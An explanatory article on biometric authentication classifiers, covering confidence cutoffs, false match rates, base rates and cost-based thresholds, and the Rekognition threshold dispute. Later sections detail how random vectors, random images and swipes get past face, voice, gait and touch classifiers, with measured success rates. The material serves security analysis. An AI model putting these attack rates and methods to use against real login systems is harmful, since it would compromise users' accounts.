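# Confidence thresholds as security controls: why a fixed probability cutoff is a weak gate for authentication

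## How a classifier authenticates a user

Biometric authentication confirms a claimed identity from a person's body or behaviour, such as a face, a voice, a gait or the way a finger moves across a touchscreen. People use it to unlock phones, open bank accounts remotely and pass identity checks at airports. The system usually relies on a classifier, a program that has learned from examples to sort inputs into classes. At each login, the classifier outputs a confidence score for how strongly the input matches the enrolled user, and the system admits the person if that score reaches a fixed threshold, such as 0.7.

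A password check needs no threshold because a typed password is either right or wrong, but two photographs of the same face never match exactly. According to NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the US standards institute's rules for login methods, sensors add noise and people present themselves differently from day to day, so the designer has to decide how much difference to tolerate. That tolerance is manageable as long as people simply show their own faces. The harder security question is what a score above 0.7 establishes when the person presenting the input wants it to be high.

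### One login from start to finish

Face ID, Apple's face recognition system for phones and tablets, begins with the usual step of enrolling the owner. A camera records the owner's face in various poses, and the device turns the recordings into a template, a vector of numbers that represents the face. According to Apple's *Biometric security*, the template stays encrypted inside the Secure Enclave, a protected part of the device with its own keys.

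When somebody later picks up the phone, the camera projects thousands of infrared dots onto the face to obtain a depth map, and also records an infrared image. A neural network then reduces this sample to a set of numbers, a step called feature extraction. If the numbers are close enough to the stored template, the phone unlocks. An app that requested the check receives only confirmation of whether it succeeded, according to Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*. The phone also uses successful logins to refine the stored data.

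Other products let the customer set the cutoff. Microsoft's Face Check compares a selfie with the photograph in a person's digital credential. Developers can set the confidence threshold to any whole number from 50 to 100, with a default of 70, according to Microsoft's *Using Face Check with Verified ID and unlocking high assurance verifications*. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Previews Face Check* (2024) reported, when the service was new, that the organisation requesting the check learns only whether the score passed and does not receive the selfie or any other detail.

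*Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes face authentication as two functions. Enroll takes a face image b and stores the template t = F(b), where F is the feature extractor. Auth takes a new image b′, computes F(b′), and accepts if the result is close enough to t.

The features depend on the trait. Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020) rebuilt four kinds of system in *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*. Their touch system described each swipe by 27 hand-defined features, and their gait system used 562. Their face and voice systems used the output of a neural network, 512 numbers for a face and 1,024 for a voice.

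### Three ways to compute the score

Zhao and colleagues trained a separate binary classifier for every user. They labelled that user's samples positive and a roughly equal number of samples from the other users negative, then trained on 70 percent of the data and tested on the rest. The trained model classifies any new vector as either this user or somebody else. Many models of this type first compute a logit, a score that can take any real value, and then convert it to a confidence score p between 0 and 1. The logit equals ln(p/(1−p)), so a confidence score of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0, 0.7 to about 0.85, and 0.99 to about 4.6.

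A single model can instead cover all enrolled users at once, with one class per person. It computes a logit for each of them, and a function called softmax turns the list of logits into positive numbers that sum to 1. If z_i is the logit for user i, that user's share is

softmax(z)_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n)).

Suppose the system has three users, and a new sample yields logits of 3 for Ana, 1 for Ben and 0 for Cleo. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the shares come to 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Someone who claims to be Ana passes a cutoff of 0.7. Only the differences between the logits matter here: logits of −7, −9 and −10 would produce exactly the same shares. A softmax score therefore measures how well the sample fits Ana compared with Ben and Cleo. (With only two classes, the difference between their logits equals the ln(p/(1−p)) of the binary case.)

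Modern face recognition mostly relies on template comparison. Developers train one network on a large collection of faces and then use it only as a feature extractor. The aim, as Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, describe it, is that images of one person should land close together and images of different people far apart. The score is the cosine similarity between the new vector and the template, which is the cosine of the angle between them:

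cos(x, t) = (x · t) / (‖x‖ ‖t‖).

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1. Most current systems scale every vector to length 1, so the denominator is 1 and the score is the sum of the products of matching entries. In two dimensions, a template (0.6, 0.8) and a sample (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while the sample (1, 0) scores 0.6 against the same template. A cutoff of 0.7 accepts the first sample and rejects the second. *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2026) points out that the accepted vectors fill a cone around the template. With a cutoff of 0.7, the cone includes every vector within about 46 degrees of the template. Adding a user requires one more template and no retraining, which is a large practical advantage over the softmax model.

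Commercial face recognition services generally return a confidence score instead of the cosine similarity, and they do not publish how they convert one to the other. Paik and colleagues approximate the conversion with a logistic function, which is an S-shaped curve. A reported confidence of 70 percent does not necessarily mean a cosine similarity of 0.7, and it is not a softmax probability either.

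### False matches and false non-matches

Wherever the cutoff is set, some scores will usually fall on the wrong side of it. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor comparisons that the system wrongly declares a match. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine comparisons that it wrongly declares a non-match. Many papers call FMR the false positive rate or false acceptance rate, and FNMR the false reject rate. These terms are equivalent at a login, but not in every setting. Biometric Update's *Standard biometrics vocabulary matters, ISO standard update coming* describes a person who truthfully claims never to have registered in a database and is rejected because of a false match.

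Suppose a test produces ten genuine scores (0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.85, 0.81, 0.76, 0.72, 0.64 and 0.55) and ten impostor scores (0.78, 0.66, 0.58, 0.49, 0.41, 0.35, 0.28, 0.22, 0.15 and 0.08). These scores are invented and overlap much more than those of a good face recognition system, but they make the trade-off between false accepts and false rejects easy to see.

| Threshold | Genuine scores refused | FNMR | Impostor scores accepted | FMR |
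|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | none | 0% | 0.58, 0.66, 0.78 | 30% |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 10% | 0.66, 0.78 | 20% |
| 0.65 | 0.55, 0.64 | 20% | 0.66, 0.78 | 20% |
| 0.70 | 0.55, 0.64 | 20% | 0.78 | 10% |
| 0.80 | 0.55, 0.64, 0.72, 0.76 | 40% | none | 0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 shuts out every impostor in the test but also rejects the real user four times in ten. At 0.65, both error rates are 20 percent. This is the equal error rate (EER), which researchers like because it describes a system in one number without requiring them to choose a threshold. It is less useful to operators. NIST observes that they usually choose a threshold that favours a low FMR, since a user whom the system wrongly refuses can often try again or log in some other way. Moving the threshold can only reduce one error by increasing the other, but a better feature extractor would lower both rates by separating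 the two lists of scores.

### The zero-effort impostor

The impostor scores in such a test come from what international standards call zero-effort impostor attempts. AKIT's *zero-effort impostor attempt*, an entry in an Estonian security glossary, reproduces the definition, in which someone submits their own biometric characteristics as if trying to match their own template, but the system compares them with another user's. The impostor does not imitate or disguise anything. Testers commonly use no live attempts at all, and instead pair images of different people from a benchmark collection of face images and measure the share of pairs that the system accepts.

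Apple's best-known figure for Face ID is a statistic of this kind. Apple states that, with a single enrolled appearance, the probability that a random person could unlock someone else's phone is less than 1 in 1,000,000. The probability is higher for twins, for siblings who look like the owner, and among children under 13, whose features may not have fully developed. A twin who glances at the phone is still a zero-effort impostor, because the twin has done nothing to create the resemblance.

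The false match rate (FMR) is the right measure of the risk from an impostor who picks a face image and tries it once. Paik and colleagues note that if the benchmark resembles the population, this impostor succeeds with a probability equal to the FMR. They also call this impostor the weakest adversary.

An attacker can hold a photograph up to the camera or wear a mask, which is a presentation attack, or bypass the sensor and feed data straight into the system, which is an injection attack. Zhao and colleagues mention a misconfigured programming interface and compromised touchscreen hardware as possible routes for injection. They argue that the usual interpretation of the false positive rate assumes a human using the same camera or touchscreen as everyone else. An attacker with programmatic access can send any image or vector in the right format and use the response to choose the next one.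 Tests on pairs of ordinary photographs don't include such inputs, so a low FMR does not limit how often the system will accept them.

### What the attacker can see

How well an attacker can choose inputs depends on how much the system reveals. With white-box access, the attacker has the whole model. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes this as full knowledge of the system and notes that it lets the attacker compute gradients, which show how to change an input to move the output as desired. The attacker can do all of this on their own computer, where the operator can't see it. An insider who can copy the model files has this access, as does a thief who steals a device and can read the model from its storage.

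Someone who steals an iPhone has the entire Face ID system, but the template and the comparison are inside the Secure Enclave. Unless the thief can break that protection, they can see only whether the phone unlocks, and after five failed attempts the phone requires the passcode.

An attacker with score-based access can submit inputs and see the returned scores, but not the model. Customers who call a face recognition service from their own software through an API have this access by design. Amazon's Rekognition returns a similarity score from 0 to 100, and the customer's software applies its own threshold, according to AWS's *Rekognition face matching*. A developer at a company that builds its login on such a service might quietly query it for scores against enrolled users. Paik and colleagues report that standards bodies often regard such insider access as unrealistic. They also stress that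 an outsider can buy the same service and score pairs of their own images. However, this does not give the outsider a score against a stranger's enrolled template. An operator who displays the score on the login page gives every visitor score-based access.

An attacker who obtains a template in a data breach knows the exact point that a new input has to approach, but may not know the feature extractor that maps inputs to points.

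An ordinary login user has decision-only access, which means they see only whether the system accepts or refuses them. Rahimi and colleagues describe this as one bit of information per attempt. A refused user does not learn whether the score was 0.69 or 0.07. Operators often limit the number of attempts too, to some tens in the deployments Paik and colleagues consider.

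## What a cutoff of 0.7 means

If the confidence score behaves like a probability, a cutoff of 0.7 can mean requiring 70 percent certainty that the right person is logging in, but whether it does depends on how many of the people trying to log in are impostors. In many commercial products the score is not a probability, so 0.7 is only a point on the vendor's own scale.

### The cutoff in logits

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, which are 7 to 3 at a cutoff of 0.7. The table below gives the odds and the logit for several cutoffs. Its last column shows how far the claimed user's logit must be above the others to reach the cutoff in a softmax model with 1,000 enrolled users, assuming all the others are equal.

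| Cutoff | Odds | Logit with two classes | Lead needed among 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 6.91 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.85 | 7.75 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 | 9.10 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 | 11.50 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 6.91 | 13.81 |

When a two-class model is undecided, its logit is 0, so an input has to raise it by only 0.85 to pass at 0.7. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 takes another 2.31, although the two scores look almost identical. How hard it is to raise a logit by 0.85 varies between models, because the scale of the logits is partly an accident of training. Doubling every logit in a two-class model would leave the ranking of all inputs unchanged but turn a score of 0.7 into 0.84. (Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, rescales logits in just this way.)

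The last column follows from the softmax formula. If there are n users and the claimed user's logit exceeds all the others by d, the claimed user's share is

e^d / (e^d + n − 1),

which reaches 0.7 when d = ln(7/3) + ln(n − 1). With three users, a lead of 1.54 is enough. A lead of 3 produces a score of 0.91 in a system with three users and 0.02 in a system with 1,000, so the same cutoff can become much stricter as more people enrol, without anybody touching the setting. Real logits are not equal, of course, and a few lookalikes may take most of the remaining share. A single rival whose logit is within 0.85 of the claimed user's is enough to keep the score below 0.7.

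### The costs behind a cutoff

Suppose now that p really is the probability that the claimant is the enrolled user. Let C_FA be the cost of a false acceptance and C_FR the cost of a false refusal, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Accepting the claimant has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA, because the claimant is an impostor with probability 1 − p. Refusing has an expected cost of p × C_FR. Accepting is cheaper when

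(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_FR, or equivalently p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_FR).

*The BOSARIS Toolkit* (Brümmer and de Villiers, 2011), a guide to software for evaluating speaker recognition, starts from the same comparison of expected costs.

A cutoff of 0.7 is therefore optimal only if C_FA/C_FR = 0.7/0.3, meaning that admitting an impostor costs 7/3 times as much as turning away the real user. That ratio might be about right for a shared photo album, but it's hard to defend for a bank account. If a false refusal costs the bank $5 in support time and a false acceptance costs $5,000, the best cutoff is 5,000/5,005, or about 0.999. With a cutoff of 0.7, the bank would admit a claimant with a 0.75 probability of being genuine, accepting an expected loss of $1,250 to avoid one of $3.75.

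### How the base rate changes the answer

The rule above needs the probability that this claimant is genuine, and no classifier can work that out from a face or a voice alone. It also depends on the base rate, the share of all claimants who are genuine. What the sample itself contributes is a likelihood ratio:

r = P(score | genuine user) / P(score | impostor).

Under Bayes' rule, the odds that a sample is genuine equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, r. Zhao and colleagues trained each user's classifier on roughly equal numbers of genuine and impostor samples, so the prior odds were about 1. If such a classifier is well calibrated, a score of 0.7 corresponds to an r of 2.33. This is weak evidence, since it means the score is only 2.33 times as common among genuine users as among impostors.

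At an ordinary login, where perhaps 999 of every 1,000 claimants are genuine, a likelihood ratio of 2.33 raises the probability that a claimant is genuine from 99.9 to 99.96 percent. Now suppose the classifier again outputs 0.7, but somebody is running through a long list of accounts and only one claimant in 1,000 is genuine. The same ratio raises the odds from 1:999 to 2.33:999, which is a probability of about 0.23 percent.

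Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart (2021), in *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier*, stress that the person who deploys the system has to supply the base rate, because a speaker verifier can't get it from the speech or from its training data. In their most extreme example, the operator assumes that every claimant is genuine when only impostors arrive, and every decision is wrong.

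They recommend keeping the likelihood ratio separate from the operator's assumptions. If π is the share of genuine claimants, the system should accept when

r ≥ (C_FA / C_FR) × (1 − π) / π.

With a cost ratio of 7/3 and equal numbers of genuine users and impostors, this threshold is 2.33. If only one claimant in 1,000 is genuine, it rises to 2,331. The natural logarithm of 2,331 is 7.75, which is also the lead required at a cutoff of 0.7 in a softmax model with 1,000 users. The two values match because a model trained on equal amounts of data from 1,000 people in effect gives each person a prior probability of 1 in 1,000.

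If an operator adjusts the threshold to the base rate, the likelihood ratios are accurate, and both kinds of error carry equal weight, the overall error rate never exceeds the equal error rate (EER), whatever the mix of claimants. Brümmer and colleagues derive this result, and *Spoof Localization as Boundary Regression* (2026), a paper on spoof detection, repeats it with the same condition on weights. The main weakness is that the likelihood ratios may be inaccurate. Brümmer and colleagues tested a standard speaker verifier on three data sets. On very clean recordings, the EER was only about 0.1 percent, but the actual error rate at the calculated thresholds was far higher. The verifier separated the speakers well, but its scores had shifted on this unfamiliar kind of recording, so a given score no longer corresponded to the same likelihood ratio.

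### Strangers and the closed set

A softmax model also divides a total probability of 1 among the enrolled users when the person at the camera is none of them. In the example with Ana, Ben and Cleo, logits of −7, −9 and −10 gave Ana a share of 0.844. A stranger who looks like none of the three, but slightly more like Ana than the others, could produce those logits. If the stranger claims to be Ana, they pass the cutoff of 0.7.

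A stranger who produces three equal logits would fail the cutoff, because each user would get a probability of only one third. But the model has no output for "none of these users". *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security* (2025), a survey of methods that recognise wireless devices by their radio signals, describes the same fault. A closed-set classifier, trained only on the legitimate devices, assigns a rogue device to whichever of them has the closest features. The survey calls this unacceptable because it admits attackers.

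The usual fix is to add an "unknown" option that takes a share of the probability. If this option has a fixed logit of 0, the stranger's score for Ana falls from 0.844 to about 0.0009, while Ana's own sample, with logits of 3, 1 and 0, still scores 0.81. The absolute size of the logits now matters. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) introduced a well-known version called OpenMax, which revises the logits and computes an explicit probability for the unknown class.

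The designer then has to estimate how often strangers appear and what vectors the model produces for them. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) makes both assumptions explicit by assigning a prior probability that the person is not enrolled and assuming that unknown people's vectors are spread evenly over all directions. It also distinguishes the false acceptance of a stranger from misidentification, where the system recognises an enrolled person as somebody else. A single cutoff on the highest score treats these two errors alike, although one may do much more harm than the other.

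### Choosing a threshold by its false match rate

Operators can choose the cutoff from measured errors, without interpreting the score. They run the system on a large number of impostor pairs, sort the scores, and place the cutoff so that only a tolerable share lies above it. With a million pairs and a target false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000, the cutoff goes just above the 101st highest score, so that 100 pairs pass. The scores can be probabilities, cosine similarities or numbers from 0 to 100, because any rescaling that preserves their order leads to the same decisions. A cosine cutoff of 0.3 could easily be stricter than a confidence cutoff of 0.99.

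This is normal practice in face recognition. Kim and colleagues cite an FMR of one in a million as a typical benchmark for high security, and NIST reports results at that rate in its test of one-to-one face matching. FMR is useful at a login because it counts only impostor comparisons, so it stays the same whether impostors make up 1 percent or 99 percent of the claimants.

Brümmer and colleagues nevertheless criticise fixing the false acceptance rate. They point out that the rate is exact only for the data the operator used to choose the threshold and may differ on new data. They also argue that costs and base rates matter even if the operator ignores them. An operator who picks 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 has made a judgement about both, and a bad choice does the same damage as a wrong base rate. This is a fair objection to picking an FMR out of habit. However, a limit on the FMR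 doesn't require a base rate, and few operators could supply a reliable one for a login because an attacker can change the share of impostors overnight.

The measurement takes a large test. Suppose the system accepts none of n independent impostor comparisons. If its true FMR were f, a clean result would have a probability of (1 − f)^n. To support the statement that the FMR is below f with 95 percent confidence, the tester needs this probability to be no more than 0.05, so

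n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3/f.

Bounding the FMR at 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 comparisons without an error, and bounding it at one in a million takes about three million. Estimating the rate takes more. Brümmer and de Villiers recommend a rule of thumb that calls for at least 30 observed errors of each kind, which means about 300,000 impostor comparisons at an FMR of 1 in 10,000.

Pairing people with one another helps reach such numbers, since 246 people produce 30,135 comparisons, but these comparisons aren't independent. Each person appears in 245 of them, so one unusually typical face could cause many of the errors. Brümmer and de Villiers generated extra impostor trials by pairing up more of the available speakers, and they leave open whether different scores from one speaker are independent. They had run short of errors after NIST's 2010 speaker recognition evaluation adopted a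 much stricter setting, which required a likelihood ratio of 999 instead of about 10 to accept. By their account, participants did not at first know how to calibrate their systems, and the evaluator underestimated how many trials the test needed.

Even a well-tested threshold can fail when conditions change. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, studied searches that determine whether the person in a photograph is in a database. They set a threshold on good-quality mugshots and then applied it to blurred and shrunken versions. Under the worst conditions, the system recognised fewer than 2 percent of the people who were in the database, but still rejected nearly everyone who was not. A login system with a poor camera might similarly lock out its real users. If the operator then lowers the cutoff to stop the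 complaints, the false match rate (FMR) rises.

Keeping the threshold fixed is not a mistake, and NIST's rules for biometric logins require it. An error rate applies only to the threshold at which it was measured, so a threshold that changed from one login to the next would have no known error rate. The problem with a bare 0.7 is that the developer often chose it without ever measuring its error rate.

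### Amazon's 80, 95 and 99

A public dispute over Amazon's Rekognition in 2018 was about a cutoff of this kind. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes a test in which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition to search 25,000 arrest photographs for every member of Congress, at the service's default threshold of 80. The test produced 28 false matches. Nearly 40 percent of the false matches were of people of color, who made up 20 percent of Congress.

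Amazon answered that the ACLU had chosen the wrong threshold. A spokesperson said that 80% was acceptable for photographs of hot dogs, chairs and animals, but that the company advised police to use at least 95% (Route Fifty, *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems*, 2018). In *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018), Matt Wood, who ran Amazon's machine learning services, soon raised that recommendation to 99%, but defended 80% as a good default for general use. He also reported that Amazon had repeated the test on a collection 30 times as large and found no misidentifications. The ACLU replied that Amazon's own website showed a threshold of 80% for "Face-Based User Verification", which is a login.

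Both sides argued about the threshold mostly without the error rates needed to interpret it. We can calculate some of these from the ACLU's figures. Searching 25,000 photographs for 535 members takes about 13.4 million comparisons. If each of the 28 members matched one wrong photograph, the FMR was about 2 in a million per comparison. Yet 28 of the 535 searches, or 5 percent, returned a false match, because every search gave the system 25,000 chances to make one. Neither rate is close to the 20 percent error that someone might expect from "80 percent confidence". Amazon's repeat test was just as incomplete, since Wood's result covered only false matches, not the true matches that a higher threshold misses.

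The scale was not consistent even within Rekognition. For *We Tested The FBI's Most Wanted List On Amazon's Celebrity Recognition Tool*, BuzzFeed News ran 507 photographs from the FBI's historical list through a separate Rekognition feature that recognises celebrities. It returned 17 matches with confidence scores from 95 to 100, and identified one murder suspect as the television painter Bob Ross with a score of 97. Amazon explained that this feature deliberately returns more lookalikes than its face comparison tool and scores them differently. A pair of images that scored 95 in one tool might score around 60 in the other. Clare Garvie, a researcher at Georgetown Law, warned that users could misread a score of 99 as 99 percent certainty that the match was the right person and not anyone else.

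The right threshold also depends on what happens after a match. *About-Face*, an analysis by the US government watchdog group POGO, reported that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, received the five best matches for every search, however low their scores. The office told Gizmodo that it did not set or use a confidence threshold. POGO considered this dangerous because it could lead police to innocent people. Patrick Grother, who ran NIST's face recognition tests, told Route Fifty that a threshold near zero can be reasonable if investigators have time to examine every candidate. An automatic login has no investigator to check the match, so anyone who scores above the cutoff gets in.

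Amazon's current documentation still gives several different thresholds. AWS's *Comparing faces in images* lists a default of 80, but most of its sample programs set the threshold to 70, so a developer who copies one of those gets 70. AWS's *Celebrity recognition compared to face search* recommends 99 for public safety. AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* gives 99 as an example for a door that checks an employee badge and a face, and 80 for a personal photo collection. Amazon's service card for face matching suggests 95 for verifying identity, and mentions a moratorium on police use of face comparison in criminal investigations.

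The service card also gives error rates, which the 2018 argument lacked. AWS reports that in a test by the laboratory iBeta on high-quality images, with the threshold at 95, the system correctly rejected at least 99.99988 percent of impostor pairs in each of six demographic groups, an FMR of about 1.2 in a million for the worst group. The highest false non-match rate in any group was about 0.03 percent. A score of 95 therefore has little to do with being 95 percent sure. The card does not give the number of comparisons, and an estimate of 1.2 in a million would need about 25 million of them to satisfy the rule of 30 errors.

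AWS advises customers to collect their own representative image pairs, label them as matches or non-matches, and try different thresholds until the error rates are acceptable. This is much better than recommending any single number. Those pairs are normally ordinary photographs, however, and in 2026 Kim and colleagues got past Rekognition's threshold of 99 with face images they had constructed for the purpose.

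## Inputs accepted far from any real user's data

An attacker can get past some classifiers with random numbers instead of a carefully constructed image, even when the false match rate (FMR) is low.

Zhao and colleagues explain why a classifier can accept inputs far from any real user's data, using the example of a system that measures a single feature, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. All of the user's samples fall below 0.5 and everybody else's fall above it, so the classifier places its boundary at 0.5. It makes no errors on anybody's data, but an attacker who submits a random number between 0 and 1 gets in half the time. This can happen with any number of features. If the first feature separates the user perfectly from everyone else, a classifier can ignore the others and still accept half of all possible inputs.

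### The volume of the acceptance region

With n features, each scaled to between 0 and 1, the possible inputs fill an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The acceptance region is the part of the cube that the classifier f accepts:

A = {x in [0,1]^n : f(x) = accept}.

If an attacker picks a vector uniformly at random, the chance that it lands in a given part of the cube is that part's share of the total volume. The whole cube has a volume of 1, so

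P(f(x) = accept, for uniform random x) = Vol(A).

The FMR is also a probability of acceptance, but for vectors from other people. Those vectors occupy very little of the cube, so a test on people's samples leaves nearly all of it unexamined. If a user's samples span half the range of every feature, the box that contains them has a volume of 2^(−n), which is about 10^(−154) for 512 features. Zhao and colleagues measured an average volume in their face data of about 6 × 10^(−98) for the user's samples and 10^(−55) for other people's.

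Training penalises a classifier only for mislabelling samples, and there are no samples far from any real user's data. Whether the classifier accepts an input there depends on where its boundary happens to run.

### Random vectors against 16 classifiers

Zhao and colleagues measured the acceptance region in practice, using data on the gait of 30 people, the swipes of 35, the faces of 100 and the voices of 118. They trained four classifiers on each dataset. A linear support vector machine (SVM) separates the user from everyone else with a flat boundary, while a radial SVM can use a curved one. The other two were a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees, and a deep neural network.

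They set the thresholds at the equal error rate (EER) and tested every user's classifier on a million random vectors. Each cell below gives the EER, then the share of random vectors the system accepted, both as percentages averaged over users.

| Trait | Linear SVM | Radial SVM | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait | 16 / 24 | 14 / 18 | 9 / 3 | 21.5 / 20 |
| Touch | 32.5 / 49 | 26.5 / 41 | 21 / 23 | 32.5 / 30 |
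| Face | 5 / 15 | 4 / 1 | 3 / 78 | 9.5 / 10 |
| Voice | 3 / 8 | 2 / 0 | 4 / 1 | 11.5 / 8 |

Nine of the 16 systems accepted random vectors at a rate higher than their equal error rate (EER). The worst was the random forest for faces, which wrongly accepted 3 percent of other people's samples but 78 percent of random vectors. At that rate, an attacker needs 1.3 attempts on average. The attacker has to know the username, the number of features and their permitted range, but nothing about the user's face.

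Some users were also far more exposed than average. The random forest for voices accepted only 1 percent of random vectors overall, but it accepted nearly all of them for one user, whose EER was about 10 percent. It accepted about half for a second user and about a third for another, although both had EERs well below 10 percent.

Raising the threshold often doesn't help. With both kinds of SVM and some of the neural networks, the share of random vectors accepted barely changed as the threshold rose. Three of the four gait classifiers still accepted a substantial share at thresholds that rejected nearly every genuine sample. Raising the threshold worked better with the random forests. A forest's confidence score is the proportion of trees that vote for the user, and trees trained on different subsets of the data tend to split their votes in regions with no data. In their conference slides,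 Zhao and colleagues show that a higher threshold reduces the share of random vectors the face forest accepts from 78 percent to zero, though it also rejects more genuine users.

Zhao and colleagues then looked for the cause using simulated data for 50 users with 50 features each. They gradually increased the standard deviation of one user's samples from 0.05 to 0.35 while keeping everyone else's at 0.2. By the end, all four types of classifier accepted nearly 100 percent of random vectors as that user's. The user's own error rates rose only slightly, and the system's average error rates did not change. Increasing the variation among the other users lowered the share of random vectors accepted, because the classifiers then treated more of the cube as impostor data.

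None of these systems was a commercial product, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that training on more impostor samples might shrink the acceptance region.

### Random images and random swipes

An attacker can submit a feature vector directly only if the system accepts one. Some designs might, because a phone can extract the features itself and send 512 numbers instead of a whole image. An attacker who can submit only images or touch recordings has less control, since the feature extractor determines which vectors can occur.

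Zhao and colleagues tested this kind of access with 100,000 images made of random coloured pixels and 100,000 random swipe recordings. The touch systems accepted between 18 and 45 percent of the swipes, not much less than their rates for random vectors. Among the face systems, the random forest's acceptance rate fell from 78 percent for random vectors to 2 percent for random images, while the radial SVM's rose from 1 percent to 9 percent.

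The feature extractor mapped all the random images to nearly the same place. Their vectors filled a box with a volume of about 5 × 10^(−390), far from the target user's data. A given user's classifier therefore probably accepts either nearly all of these images or nearly none, depending on which side of its boundary that spot falls. If so, an average acceptance rate of 9 percent would mean that about one user in eleven is exposed to almost any random image. A complete system would normally run a face detector first, which would find no face in such an image, but the experiment skipped that step.

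### Training on noise

An obvious fix is to fill the regions that contain no real data with training examples labelled as impostors. Zhao and colleagues did this by generating as many noise vectors as the user had samples. They drew each feature from a beta distribution, which covers the interval from 0 to 1, and chose its shape so that the values tended to lie far from the user's average.

The face forest's acceptance of random vectors fell from 78 percent to zero, and its EER stayed at 3 percent. Acceptance fell in 14 of the 16 systems, and the other two had started at 1 percent or less. The EER rose in three systems, by at most 5 percentage points. The linear SVMs for face and voice improved least. Their acceptance fell from 15 to 11 percent and from 8 to 6 percent, respectively, and stayed above their error rates. Their flat boundary can only divide the cube in two, so it can't enclose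 one person's data.

Training on this noise did little to stop random images from being accepted, because the noise rarely fell in the tiny region where the images' vectors lie. The radial SVM still accepted 9 percent of the images. When Zhao and colleagues also trained on vectors extracted from random images and swipes, acceptance of such inputs fell to 3 percent or less in all eight systems. Their repair works well when the designer has anticipated the type of noise, but they did not test it against an attacker who adjusts the noise in response.

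### Why confidence can grow with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, inherently give very high confidence far from their training data. A ReLU network combines linear steps with the function max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Inside each region it is affine, meaning that every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

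The theorem assumes that no two classes have logits with the same linear part in any region, which is almost always true of a trained network. Then for almost every input x there is a class k such that

softmax(f(αx))_k → 1 as α → ∞.

In other words, multiplying nearly any input by a large enough number makes the network almost certain of some class.

To see why, follow the ray αx outward from the origin. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one of them can't enter it again. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually reach one that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of class l is α(v_l · x) + a_l, where v_l and a_l are fixed for that region. One class, k, has the largest value of v_l · x, except for a negligible set of inputs that produce ties. The softmax share of class k is

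1 / (1 + Σ_(l≠k) e^(α(v_l − v_k)·x + a_l − a_k)).

As α grows, every exponent falls towards minus infinity. The sum shrinks to 0 and the share approaches 1.

Suppose the logit of a two-class model is 0.1α − 2 along some ray. The confidence score passes 0.7 when α is about 28.5 and 0.999 when α is about 89. A higher cutoff moves the crossing point further out but doesn't remove it, and neither does dividing all the logits by a constant. But the theorem doesn't imply that an attacker can choose the class. Along other rays, the same model's confidence that the input comes from an impostor approaches 1.

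Some models avoid the problem. In a radial basis function network, the influence of each training sample fades with distance. Hein and colleagues show that far from all samples such a network gives every class about the same share. With two classes this is 0.5, which fails a cutoff of 0.7. (A radial SVM is similar but adds a constant to its score, and that constant alone decides how it treats very distant inputs.)

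### Inputs with a limited range

The theorem does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues point out, because pixel values are bounded and a valid image cannot be scaled indefinitely. But this limit does not guarantee low confidence. Hein and colleagues scaled random images until image classifiers reported 99.9 percent confidence, then moved the values back into the valid range. Ordinarily trained models were still more than 95 percent confident on at least 98.7 percent of the results. A range check would not have stopped the random vectors of Zhao and colleagues either, since all of them were inside the cube.

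Hein and colleagues tried two training remedies. The first adds noise images and trains the model to give every class the same confidence on them. The second changes each pixel of a noise image by up to 0.3 to find the version on which the model is most confident, then trains the model to lower its confidence there. The table shows the average confidence in the top class for models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so the lowest possible value is 0.1.

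| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs from the ten classes | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Photographs from other classes | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

Training on noise made the model uncertain about noise, but slightly adjusting the pixels restored almost complete confidence. The repair by Zhao and colleagues resembles training on noise, so there is reason to doubt that it would stop an attacker who can adjust inputs. Worst-case training resisted such adjustments much better, but neither training method made the model less confident about photographs of unfamiliar things.

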